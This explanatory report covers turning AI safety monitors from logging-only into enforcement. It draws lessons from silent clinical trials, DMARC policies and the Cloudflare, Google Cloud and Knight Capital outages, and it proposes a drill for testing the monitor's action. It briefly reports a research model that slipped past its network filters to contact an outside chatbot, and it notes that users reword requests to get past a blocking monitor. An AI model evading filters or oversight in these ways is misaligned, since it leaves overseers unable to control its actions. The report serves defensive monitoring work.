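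In departments that didn't already screen every patient for suicide risk, 58 visits were followed by an attempt. Of these, 29 were among the 10% of visits with the highest predicted risk, so flagging that 10% would have detected half of the 58. Two of the 23,589 visits with a predicted risk near zero were followed by an attempt. Calculating the detection rate and the number of attempts after near-zero-risk visits required records of unflagged visits as well as flagged ones.

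Later diagnoses are still an imperfect standard. The Vanderbilt researchers had no data on causes of death, so they couldn't count deaths by suicide. In Toronto, whether a child had surgery depended partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

An AI lab rarely gets even this much, because most conversations end without anyone learning what the user did next. There are exceptions. For example, if a monitor flags an AI agent's code as sabotaged, later tests may show whether it was. *AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials to measure an early outcome that correlates with the outcome of interest. For a lab, this might be a reviewer's grade.

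A method from Greater Manchester would suit a lab better, because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial X-ray model in shadow mode across seven hospital trusts for two months. They measured its detection rate on old X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, and its flag rate on 13,802 current X-rays. To estimate false positives, they assumed that 1% of the current patients had a detectable cancer:

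- expected cancers: 1% of 13,802 = 138
- cancers flagged, at a detection rate of 95.87%: 132
- all X-rays flagged, at 21.64%: 2,987
- false positives: (2,987 − 132) / (13,802 − 138) = 20.9%

The assumption matters little when the disease is rare. With a cancer rate of 0.5% or 2%, the false-positive rate would still have been between 20% and 21.5%. A lab could make the same kind of estimate with a labelled set of harmful conversations and a few weeks of shadow logs, but it would have the same weakness. The old X-rays included only cancers that had led a radiologist to report an abnormality, so the detection rate excludes cancers that are invisible on an X-ray. A labelled set similarly leaves out attacks nobody has recognised.

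The researchers used these figures to decide which of the model's 124 possible findings should move an X-ray up the queue. A list of 18 findings would have caught 91% of the cancers and flagged 11% of current X-rays. A list of 41 would have caught 97% and flagged 38%. Clinicians chose a list of 32, which caught 96% and flagged 22%. A monitoring team could offer its product managers a similar choice of settings, which might be easier to discuss than an AUROC.

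### Output that cannot change the treatment

Once doctors act on a model's warnings, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose 100 patients are about to become seriously ill and the model flags 80 of them. If doctors see the flags and prevent the illness in 60, the records will show only 40 ill patients, of whom the model flagged 20. Its detection rate will appear to be 50% instead of 80%, and the 60 successes will look like false alarms. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which this effect made successful models appear to get worse. Retraining a model on records like these could make it worse.

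Hiding the output prevents this, but patients still receive ordinary care. The Vanderbilt model did little better than chance at predicting suicide attempts in the psychiatric hospital, with an AUROC of 0.544. Walsh and colleagues suggest this was partly because psychiatric staff were already treating the risk the model was meant to predict.

A lab's monitor shares this advantage as long as it stays in shadow mode and nobody trains the model on its scores. Once the monitor starts blocking requests, some users will reword theirs until one gets through. Its detection rate may therefore fall below the rate measured in shadow mode.

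### When the silent model sees danger

For each of those 29 high-risk visits at Vanderbilt, a computer produced a warning that no clinician saw, and the patient attempted suicide within a month of discharge. Readers may fairly ask whether the researchers should have intervened.

The argument for keeping the warnings silent is that nobody yet knew whether they were useful. Doctors would have had to follow up about 225 visits in the highest-risk group for each one that preceded an attempt. In Toronto, acting on the model's first silent predictions would have meant treating every child as a likely surgical case. Clinicians were also already caring for the patients, so the patients lost nothing they would otherwise have had.

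That argument weakens as results come in. Walsh and colleagues concluded that following up a few hundred patients for each attempt was feasible. Once it has done this follow-up, a hospital can no longer cite ignorance as its reason for staying silent. A silent trial should therefore have an end date and a planned decision. An unused lab monitor often has neither and may stay silent for years, as some email security policies do.

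Vanderbilt's ethics board let the researchers run the model without patients' consent because asking everyone across a health system was impractical and the model triggered no alerts. In Greater Manchester, the researchers anonymised the output before analysing it and ruled out any action on individual patients. The hospitals approved the study as a service evaluation, which didn't need formal ethical approval.

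Some ethics boards advise researchers to collect signs of danger only if someone can act on them. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, give the example of an anonymous online study, where a board may tell researchers not to ask about suicidal intent. They object that this limits what researchers can learn about dangerous conditions as they occur. They also ask whether an algorithm still in development should ever trigger an intervention, and report no broad agreement on the threshold for intervening.

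According to the ACR Bulletin (2023), radiologists at Emory University say a physician should review any unexpected finding AI makes while assisting with a current patient, and pass it on as needed. But when researchers run a model over thousands of old scans, following up every finding may not be feasible. Their obligations to patients then depend on how accurate the model is, how old the scans are, who is available to review the findings and whether the patients are still easy to reach. The radiologists recommend that departments consider writing down their policy.

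*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a rule that one health system used for AI findings nobody had looked at. Its radiologists could see the AI's results for urgent CT scans but didn't always open them. The system emailed a quality team when the AI gave a high probability of a bleed, fracture or clot, the radiologist's report said there was none, and nobody had viewed the AI's result. Over two and a half years, the AI marked 12,412 scans as positive, and only 46 of them met all three conditions. In 26 of those 46, the radiologist had missed a real problem, and 85% of the corrections came within 24 hours.

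### A rule for a lab monitor

A lab that banned collecting signs of danger could not run the monitor at all. Anonymising the log is better for privacy and is enough for measuring a flag rate, but it relies on a safeguard that a lab may lack. Radiologists in Greater Manchester read the X-rays whatever the model found, whereas usually no person reads a chatbot conversation. If the monitor records somebody getting help with a weapon, its log may be the only warning.

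The emailed alert is the most suitable design for a lab to copy. The lab could notify a named person only when the monitor's score is extremely high, the main model has complied with the request, and no other safeguard has acted. If these conditions reduced flags by the same proportion as the CT rule did, a product with about 500 flags a day, as in the earlier example, would have about two alerts a day.

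In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested software that flagged 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays for possible missed findings. A radiologist sorted through these in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and passed 47 to the hospitals, which confirmed 35. Conversations take longer to judge than X-rays, and at a minute each, 500 flagged conversations would fill a working day.

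Alerting a person is a form of enforcement, so the team needs permission for it. A product manager who won't let the monitor block replies may still agree to two alert emails a day, because users wouldn't notice them. The team should mark the cases that triggered an alert in the log, since any action taken in response could change what the user does next.

If the lab refuses even that, staff will still read a sample of flagged conversations to grade the monitor, and they may eventually find something serious. The evidence is then a person's judgment that the conversation is dangerous, rather than an untested score, so the reviewer should report it as they would if they had found it any other way. Before the run starts, the team should agree in writing what counts as serious, who receives the report and how quickly that person must respond.

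Some labs may be tempted not to keep a log, since an unread warning could count against them later. The nearest evidence comes from mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that radiologists may face an "AI penalty" when an AI system detects an abnormality they missed. Jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. In a case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, half sided with the patient, but only a third did when told the AI's error rate. A lab that has graded its monitor's flags could at least show how many were false alarms and why it acted on only a few.

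## Email and web security policies that only report

DMARC is a standard for dealing with forged email. The owner of an internet domain can leave a DMARC policy in logging-only mode indefinitely, and more than half of those who publish one do. A hospital's silent trial, by contrast, usually ends because the researchers have a study to finish. DMARC's history is a large natural test of whether running a policy silently leads to enforcing it.

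### How DMARC works

Anyone can put a false sender address on an email. Two checks, SPF and DKIM, help detect this. Under SPF, the domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail, and under DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature. But a forger can pass either check with their own domain while the reader sees somebody else's address. A newer check, DMARC, therefore requires a message to pass SPF or DKIM for the domain the reader sees.

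The owner publishes a short record that asks other people's mail servers to treat failures in one of three ways. "None" asks for no special treatment, "quarantine" asks for the message to go to the junk folder, and "reject" asks the server to refuse it. The record can also give an address for reports, as in this example:

v=DMARC1; p=none; rua=mailto:reports@example.gov

The current version of the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, edited by Herr and Levine (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). It defines a "Monitoring Mode" that corresponds to shadow mode. A domain is in this mode if its policy is "none" and its owner receives reports and uses them to correct the domain's mail. By that definition, a domain whose owner publishes "none" but ignores the reports isn't in Monitoring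 Mode.

### Finding the legitimate mail that enforcement would block

Participating mail providers send the owner a summary about once a day. It shows which servers sent mail in the domain's name, how many messages each sent and whether they passed. With invented numbers, a government agency's first report might look like this:

| Sender | Messages | Result | What the agency finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
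| The agency's own server | 40,000 | Pass | |
| A newsletter service | 6,000 | Fail | Authorised, but doesn't sign its mail |
| A payroll company | 1,200 | Fail | Authorised, but signs with its own domain |
| Unknown servers | 900 | Fail | Probably forgeries |

If the agency switched to "reject" that day, it would be asking other servers to refuse 8,100 messages, 7,200 of them legitimate. It can first get the newsletter service and the payroll company to sign with its domain, so that only the forgeries fail.

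The guidance in *BOD 18-01*, a 2017 order from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to federal agencies, recommends starting with the most critical known senders, such as payroll and alerts. Staff then work out which of the remaining failures come from authorised senders. DHS discourages deep analysis of failures from unauthorised senders, because the reports are meant to get the domain ready for "reject".

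Herr and Levine point out that this work can take many months because some senders are rarely active. A company that mails tax forms once a year might not appear in eleven months of reports. They also advise against "reject" for domains whose users post to mailing lists, since lists often alter messages in ways that make them fail authentication. If such a domain wants to use "reject" anyway, it should first spend at least a month at "none" and then an equally long period at "quarantine".

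False alarms are easier to eliminate in DMARC than in an AI monitor. A false alarm about a payroll company's mail stops once the company signs its mail correctly, but a classifier will keep misjudging some harmless requests no matter how long its owners study the log. Domain owners can see when they have fixed nearly all their DMARC false alarms, so one might expect most of them to finish.

### Most domains stay at "none"

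*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) reported that 30,594 of the million most popular websites had a valid DMARC record in January 2017, and that 76% of those were set to "none". Artem Berezin, who now scans the top million domains daily, found records at 458,467 of them. He reported through the Internet Society that only 46.9% of those fully enforced "quarantine" or "reject", a slightly smaller share than a month earlier. In a scan of 5.5 million domains for DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026), 57.9% of those with a DMARC record had it set to "none".

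Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of DMARC publishers at "none" stayed at about 56%, because new domains replaced those that moved on. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 1.8 million domains, and DMARC Report (2026) gives the underlying counts. The number of enforcing domains rose from 233,249 to 411,935, while the number at "none" grew from roughly 290,000 to 525,996. Raw counts need some caution, because a single operator can create records for thousands of domains at once. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* (2026) describes surges of up to millions of records, most of which often disappeared within a few quarters.

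To find out what individual owners do, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned the same 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The 54,961 valid records at the start divided as follows:

| Policy on 1 April 2025 | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effective enforcement, no report address | 8,508 | 15.5% |
| No effective enforcement, with a report address | 19,625 | 35.7% |
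| Enforcement for only some messages | 983 | 1.8% |
| At least quarantine for all messages | 11,163 | 20.3% |
| Reject for all messages | 14,682 | 26.7% |

The first two rows include some domains that enforce a policy on their main address but leave subdomains open to forgery.

Of the 19,625 domains that received reports without enforcing, 1,257 had moved to quarantine by December and 968 to full rejection, a total of 11% in eight months. If owners kept moving at that rate, half of the original group would still not be enforcing after nearly four years.

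Domains without a report address moved to enforcement even less often. The most common published routes add up to about 330 of 8,508 domains, or 4%. Owners who ask for reports are probably more serious about security to begin with, so this difference doesn't prove that reports cause enforcement.

There is better evidence that a reporting stage helps enforcement last. During the study, 1,161 domains went straight from no record to one that gave a report address and asked for quarantine or rejection of all failing messages, and 344 of them (30%) later went back to having no record. Länge and colleagues suspect that too many legitimate messages were failing. Of the roughly 1,300 domains that moved from reports only to quarantine by the most common routes, 80 (6%) went back to reports only. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted unreachable domains as having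 no record.

### Reports that nobody receives

Three in ten of the domains without effective enforcement had no report address. Their owners got no record of what enforcement would have blocked, so these domains were not in shadow mode.

One explanation is that large email providers require senders only to publish a DMARC record. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending them 5,000 or more emails a day would have to use DMARC, and Microsoft followed in 2025. All three accept a policy of "none" and recommend reports without requiring them. Of the 4,069 domains that published their first valid record during the study by Länge and colleagues, 31% chose no effective enforcement and no reports, which meets the requirement but achieves little else. In Berezin's data, a very large part of the internet did only the minimum required.

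Some domain owners ask for reports but can't receive them. Of the 625 invalid records that Länge and colleagues examined, 122 gave a report address whose domain had no working mail server. Another 202 had a malformed address, often because the owner had left out "mailto:". A safety team can make a similar mistake by sending a monitor's weekly summary to the mailbox of someone who has left.

A typing error can also turn an enforcement policy into one that only reports. In 11 records the policy was invalid, with values such as "quarantinei" and "reject/quarantine". Under the 2026 standard, a mail server must treat an invalid policy as "none" if the record contains a valid report address. The owner may believe the domain is protected when it is only being monitored, and would need to send a forged test email to find out.

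### Directive 18-01: an order with a date

DHS issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01 on 16 October 2017. Unlike the mailbox providers, it told agencies when reporting had to end.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2017 | Submit a plan to DHS and begin work |
| 15 December 2017, then every 30 days | Report progress until the plan is complete |
| 15 January 2018 | Publish at least "none", with a report address |
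| 16 October 2018 | Publish "reject" for all messages, with no weaker policy on subdomains |

DHS also required agencies to add it as a recipient of their reports once it had a central mailbox, so someone outside each agency could see the same evidence.

About a fifth of federal domains had a DMARC record when the order was issued, according to Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline*. The security company Agari found that 63% of agencies had one by the January deadline, according to Fortra's *Federal Government DMARC Adoption Surges* (2018).

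Agari's Peterson said in eWeek's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* that publishing a "none" policy took five minutes and that the challenge was getting from there to "reject". Agari's count of domains at "reject" rose from 64% in September 2018 to 74% at the October deadline, according to Fortra (2018). Other companies used different lists of domains and got lower figures. Proofpoint found 60.5% compliant, and Valimail found 57% of 1,315 domains compliant, up from 50% at the start of October.

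These figures somewhat overstate the achievement. MediaPost's *U.S. Agencies Comply As DMARC Email Deadline Nears* reports that 60% of the federal domains at "reject" were set up not to send email. Their owners had little legitimate mail to lose, so the switch was easy. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* reports that only 28 of the 278 domains Agari counted as late were of this kind. The other 90% sent real email and, as Peterson told eWeek, probably couldn't switch to "reject" without disrupting it. He added that an agency could also comply by giving DHS a plan.

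Even so, more than half of federal domains reached "reject" within a year of the order. Among popular domains that received reports without enforcing, only 11% moved to full enforcement in eight months of 2025. The two groups differ in many ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the order mattered.

For a safety team, the directive is an example of how an organization can suddenly become willing to enforce a policy. Most agencies had no reports to consult when DHS issued it. But DMARC had a logging setting and mail providers were already sending reports, so DHS could order nine months of logging before agencies had to reject mail that failed the check, and nobody had to build the logging first. Agencies that were already reading reports in 2017 presumably had a head start, but measuring it would require comparing their progress with that of the others.

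A lab with heavy traffic would need less time to gather evidence than a domain owner adopting DMARC, since it can measure a monitor's flag rate within a day. Domain owners spend most of a months-long DMARC rollout finding forgotten senders and getting them to change. The closest equivalent for a monitor is tracing its recurring false alarms and agreeing on what should happen after a flag. A team can do both before it has permission to enforce.

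### Report-only policies on web pages

A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the sources from which a page may load scripts, images and other content. If an attacker inserts a malicious script from any other source, the browser refuses to load it. The site can instead send the policy in report-only form, and the browser then loads everything and reports to the site what it would have blocked.

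Suppose a shop's policy allows scripts only from its own server, but its checkout page uses a script from a payment company. If the policy is report-only, customers can still pay, and the shop learns that it left the payment company off the list of allowed sources. If the shop had enforced the policy, the checkout would have failed.

These reports are harder to clear up than DMARC reports. Browser extensions can add their own scripts to a page, so the shop may get reports about content it never published. Its marketing staff may also add an analytics tool just after someone has corrected the list. An operator who waits for the reports to stop may wait forever, and an AI monitor has the same problem because its traffic keeps changing. In both cases, a workable target has to allow for some false reports.

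A site can send an enforced policy and a report-only policy with the same page. The enforced policy might block scripts from sources outside a broad list, while the other only reports scripts that a much narrower list would block. A safety team could similarly ask for a monitor that blocks only requests scoring above 0.99 but logs everything above 0.80. The product manager would be agreeing to very few interruptions, and the team could test the blocking step on real traffic.

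DMARC also has a stage between logging and enforcement. Domain owners could once ask mail servers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages, and a Google plan quoted by DHS had 13 steps, from "none" through 1% quarantine to full rejection. Herr and Levine explain that the new standard drops this setting because mail servers seldom applied percentages other than 0 and 100 accurately. But 0% was useful because some mailing lists responded to it by rewriting the sender's address, which prevented failures further along. Owners could compare reports from before and after setting 0% to estimate how much of their mail went through lists that did not rewrite addresses. The new standard keeps this option as a test flag. A policy of "none" would not have shown how others would respond to a stricter policy, and it can't reveal faults that appear only when enforcement begins.

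### Readiness or a substitute for a decision

An owner who has kept a policy at "none" for a long time may be ready to enforce it, or may be leaving it there instead of deciding. The policy alone doesn't show which. Readiness is more likely if somebody reads the reports, the number of unexplained failures is falling, and the owner can say what would have to be true before switching. The domains with no report address fail the first test. For the others, public records can't show whether anyone reads the reports, and Länge and colleagues did not study owners' reasons.

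The strongest evidence on how to get owners to move from reporting to enforcement is for setting a deadline, provided the deadline is for enforcement. The mailbox providers and DHS both set deadlines, but the providers asked only for a record, and owners mostly published one without moving to enforcement.

The evidence that it helps to have a responsible owner with enough time is weaker. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) reports that, among the top 1,000 domains, 83.4% of those with a DMARC record enforced a policy, compared with 57.4% among domains ranked between 90,000 and 100,000. EasyDMARC attributes a similar gap between the largest American companies and smaller, fast-growing ones to staff and visibility, and to the number of outside services that send mail for the smaller firms. Big organisations also differ in other ways that could explain the gap, such as how often criminals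 impersonate them.

Herr and Levine say an owner should be satisfied that all its legitimate mail passes before it leaves "none". But an owner can always suspect that it has forgotten another sender, and the standard sets a minimum time at "none" for some domains but no maximum for any. DHS set both a deadline for leaving "none" and a clear end state, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

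A safety team usually can't order its lab to enforce anything, but it can ask for a deadline for the decision. Before the monitor starts logging, the team and the product manager might agree that it should flag less than 0.1% of traffic over 30 days and catch at least 85% of planted test prompts. If it meets both targets, the product manager decides by 1 March whether to enforce it. The manager can refuse, but should give a reason and name an event that would reopen the question, such as a serious incident or a more capable model. The team can then judge whether that event is likely enough to justify keeping the monitor running. If nobody can name such an event, the team has a good reason to switch the monitor off.

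## Switches and code that failed on first use: Cloudflare, Google Cloud and Knight Capital

Giving a monitor permission to enforce does little good if the action that follows a flag doesn't work. On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training got around its network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*.

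The detection had worked. OpenAI could have logged such alerts for months beforehand without finding the fault, because shadow mode never triggers the stop. Cloudflare, Google and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have published detailed accounts of similar failures, in which a switch or code broke the first time it was used, or the first time in years.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

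Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and its firewall checks requests for attacks. In early December 2025, its engineers were hurrying to protect customers against a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. The firewall holds the body of each request in memory while checking it. The engineers began raising the limit on how much it could hold per request from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, so that it could check larger requests.

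While releasing this change gradually, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules before customers get them couldn't handle the new size. The tool has no effect on traffic, so it was in effect running in shadow mode. Nobody needed it at the time, so the engineers turned it off.

That second change went out at 08:47 UTC through a system that updates every server within seconds, and websites began returning error pages. Automatic alerts led the engineers to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. According to Cloudflare (2025), the affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic the company serves. All of them used both an older version of its proxy software and its standard set of firewall rules.

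The bug was in how the software handled its off-switch for rules. Most firewall rules block a request, log it or skip it. An "execute" rule runs a second set of rules instead, and the testing tool relied on one. Engineers had used the off-switch several times to disable rules that caused problems, but never on an "execute" rule.

When an "execute" rule runs, the software adds a compartment to that rule's record to hold the results of the second set. Once all the rules have run, a few lines of code go through the records and, if a rule's action is "execute", put the results in its compartment. The off-switch correctly skipped the test rules, so the software never made compartments for them. But their records still listed the action as "execute", so the code tried to fill a compartment that didn't exist and stopped with an error. The visitor then got an error page instead of the website. Checking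 first that the compartment existed would have prevented the outage. The mistake had been in the code for many years.

The test rules were already running silently, and the faulty line of code failed only when somebody turned them off, so more shadow running would not have found the bug. Trying the off-switch once on a test server, with an "execute" rule and the older proxy, would have exposed it.

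The engineers were careful with the change to live protection but released the apparently harmless one everywhere at once. A safety team could easily make the same mistake when switching off a shadow monitor, because a system that changes nothing seems safe to remove. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, strongly supports off-switches, but he points out in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) that every reliability feature adds complexity and can therefore fail in new ways.

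### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Code can be installed on every server without ever having run. On 29 May 2025 Google released a new feature for Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. The rollout went region by region, which normally lets engineers stop at the first sign of trouble. But the new code ran only after a particular policy change, and no such change arrived during the rollout, so the engineers saw no sign of trouble. These details come from Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report.

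At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code tried to read a missing value, much as Cloudflare's did six months later, and Service Control crashed. Whenever it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

The engineers had given the new code an emergency off-switch, which Google calls a red button. They identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 minutes and finished rolling it out within 40 minutes. The switch stopped the crashes, so nobody had to write a fix during the outage.

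But the button couldn't restore normal service by itself. In the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. They lacked the common precaution of waiting a random and increasing time before each retry. Service in the Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Google's preliminary times, preserved in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), suggest that even the other regions needed about two hours.

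An outage at Microsoft in November 2026 suggests that the button shortened Google's outage. *Microsoft's outage started with a fix* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a defect that shipped in July and caused no trouble for about four months, until rerouted traffic and missing server capacity triggered it. Engineers had no recent change to undo, so they had to find the cause and write a fix while customers were offline. The outage lasted 20 hours, but it differed from Google's in too many ways for the button to explain the whole gap in duration.

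Running Google's new quota checks in logging-only mode would not have exposed the bug before 12 June, because the checks would still have had no policy to process. When the blank policy arrived, the logging-only checks would have tried to read it and crashed too. If they ran in the same program as the real checks, they would have taken Google Cloud down without enforcing anything. A shadow monitor should therefore run separately from the product, or at least so that its errors can't stop a reply.

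In its report, Google blames missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, and says that a flag would have let engineers catch the bug in staging, a trial environment. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks how Google can know this, given that the bug didn't appear in production until two weeks after the release. His doubt seems justified, because somebody would have had to send the code a policy of the right kind, preferably a defective one, to find the bug beforehand. A flag would still have confined the crash to the regions where the new checks were on, provided that the checks were still off in some regions on 12 June.

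A safety filter has failed in a similar way. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the filtering service behind all of Google's Gemini models activated a code path that mishandled certain requests. The service lost capacity, and business customers got errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Automatic monitoring alerted the engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the old configuration.

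### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a reused flag activated code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) identifies the code as Power Peg, a function in Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares already traded and stopped the function when the customer's order was complete.

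Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would have sent orders indefinitely if anything had called it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, technicians copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The flag would now turn on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

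On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server received 212 customer orders carrying the flag. In about 45 minutes, it sent out millions of orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and short positions worth about $3.15 billion.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made things worse, because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Reverting to an older version is usually safe, but here the older version contained the fault and incoming orders still carried the flag.

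From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation, or making the emails part of Knight's monitoring, could have prevented the loss, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

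Ordinary shadow running would probably not have exposed the broken counter. If Knight had let Power Peg calculate orders without sending them, no trades would have come back to be counted. Even a working Power Peg would have kept producing orders, so the log would have looked the same with or without the fault. Knight needed a test with simulated trades. A shadow run could have helped Knight find the missed server, but only if the log had recorded which version each server was running.

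Testing an AI agent monitor in shadow mode can miss the same kind of problem. Suppose an agent is programmed to retry any step that fails. In shadow mode, the monitor flags a step once and lets it through, and the agent moves on. Under enforcement, the monitor blocks the step and the agent retries it, and this may repeat until money or time runs out. The shadow log would contain one flag and no sign that a loop could occur.

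### A drill for the monitor's action

Companies rarely publish a report when a switch works, so these incidents can't show how often an untested action fails. Cloudflare's off-switch had worked on earlier occasions. But each fault lay somewhere that normal operation never reached, and a team can reach the same places in its own monitor deliberately. A drill could go like this:

1. Turn on enforcement for a few test accounts and leave everyone else on logging only.
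2. From those accounts, send planted harmful prompts and some ordinary requests by every route that customers use. The monitor must block the harmful ones and let the ordinary ones through.
3. Check that the user sees the intended message, that no part of the blocked reply gets out, and that the alert reaches a person who responds.
4. Let a test agent retry a blocked step, and check that it gives up.
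5. Stop the monitor while enforcement is still on, and see whether replies go out unchecked or not at all.
6. Use the emergency off-switch, time it, and send the prompts again. Nothing should be blocked, and the log should still record the flags.
7. Return the accounts to logging only and have a second person confirm it.

The drill can reuse the planted prompts that measure a monitor's detection rate, but with a different pass mark. The team should pick prompts that the monitor reliably flags, so that if one gets through, the fault is almost certainly in the action the flag should trigger and not in the scoring.

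The prompts also have to reach every server. Suppose one server in eight lacks the current version, as at Knight, and each prompt goes to a random server. Twenty prompts would all miss the faulty server about 7% of the time, and the team would need 35 to reduce that chance to below 1%. With one faulty server in a hundred, it would need 459. Querying each server for its version is quicker.

Step 6 has to be done more than once, because a monitor with three settings (off, logging only and enforcement) can change setting in six ways. A monitor that has only run in shadow mode may have gone through just one of these changes, from off to logging. Cloudflare's engineers followed a written procedure for their off-switch, but they had never tried the switch on that kind of rule. If the monitor can take several actions, such as blocking, alerting and ending a session, the team should try the switch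 with each of them.

The switch for blocking should be separate from the switch for logging. The flag that disabled Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers on its contractor platforms turned off both, which helped the gap last eleven months.

A fast switch can also spread a fault quickly. Cloudflare's system spread the faulty change across its network within about a minute, whereas Google needed 40 minutes to stop its crashes everywhere. A team will want a fast switch for emergencies, but can shut down a shadow monitor over a day or two, starting with a single server. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* confirms that it can handle control flags like the one behind the December outage.

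In step 5, the lab has to decide beforehand what should happen when the monitor breaks. Under its new rules, Cloudflare falls back on the last working configuration if possible, and has otherwise decided case by case whether to serve traffic with reduced functions or refuse it. A lab might reasonably withhold replies when its bioweapons monitor is down but not when a monitor for mild rudeness is. In the February incident, Google's customers got errors instead of unfiltered answers, which suggests that its filter blocks replies when it fails. A lab that lets replies through during an outage needs an alarm, or the product may run unprotected without anyone knowing.

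Someone other than the person who built the switch should use it in the drill. Cloudflare secures its own systems with its own products, so an outage can lock its engineers out of the tools they need to end it. The company has created backup access for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 employees practised emergency procedures. Google had a related problem in June 2025, when its outage took down its public status system and delayed the first notice to customers by about an hour. On a small team, it may be enough for a colleague to turn off enforcement from written instructions while the monitor's owner watches silently.

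Test accounts on the real servers are better than a separate test system. Microsoft tested its July change on less powerful machines than it used in production, and the defect was more likely to appear on newer machines with more processor cores. But a drill on real servers can disturb real users, so a team should try it on a test system first, then run it on the real servers at a quiet hour.

The drill includes cleaning up afterwards. In October 2011, less than a year before its large loss, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Enforcement on test accounts should end automatically after a few hours, in case somebody forgets step 7.

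A monitor's flag also needs a name that is never reused. After the team deletes the monitor, an old copy of its code may remain on a server the team missed, or return when engineers restore an earlier version. If a new feature uses the same flag name, turning on that feature could start the old monitor. The team can keep a list of retired names and have the automatic checks on new code reject any flag that matches one, which takes perhaps an hour to set up.

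How often to repeat the drill is a question that nuclear power stations have studied for their emergency generators.

### When to delete a dormant monitor

Many engineers would say that a monitor nobody uses should not be in the codebase. *Simplicity*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, argues against putting unwanted code behind a flag in case someone needs it later. Engineers can restore deleted code from version control. The chapter compares code behind a permanently disabled flag to a time bomb and gives Knight as the example.

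This argument is right about a monitor whose flag is off. The monitor goes out of date as the model changes, just as a deleted one would, so keeping it in the product saves little more than the work of restoring the files, and its code might run unexpectedly. In shadow mode, everything except the monitor's action runs, and the drill exercises the action. A team that only has the resources to replay stored prompts after each model update can keep the scorer and the prompts outside the product and delete the production code.

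Without a deadline, flags tend to pile up. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced the flags in two large open-source projects. Developers of Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, added 603 flags in eight and a half years and removed 448. Developers of GitLab, a platform for writing software, added 3,442 in five years and removed 3,038. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab, so a monitor that waits a year for a decision would be normal in Kubernetes but overdue in GitLab. Kubernetes developers write an owner's name and a planned removal version next to a flag's definition, and a safety team could do the same in five minutes.

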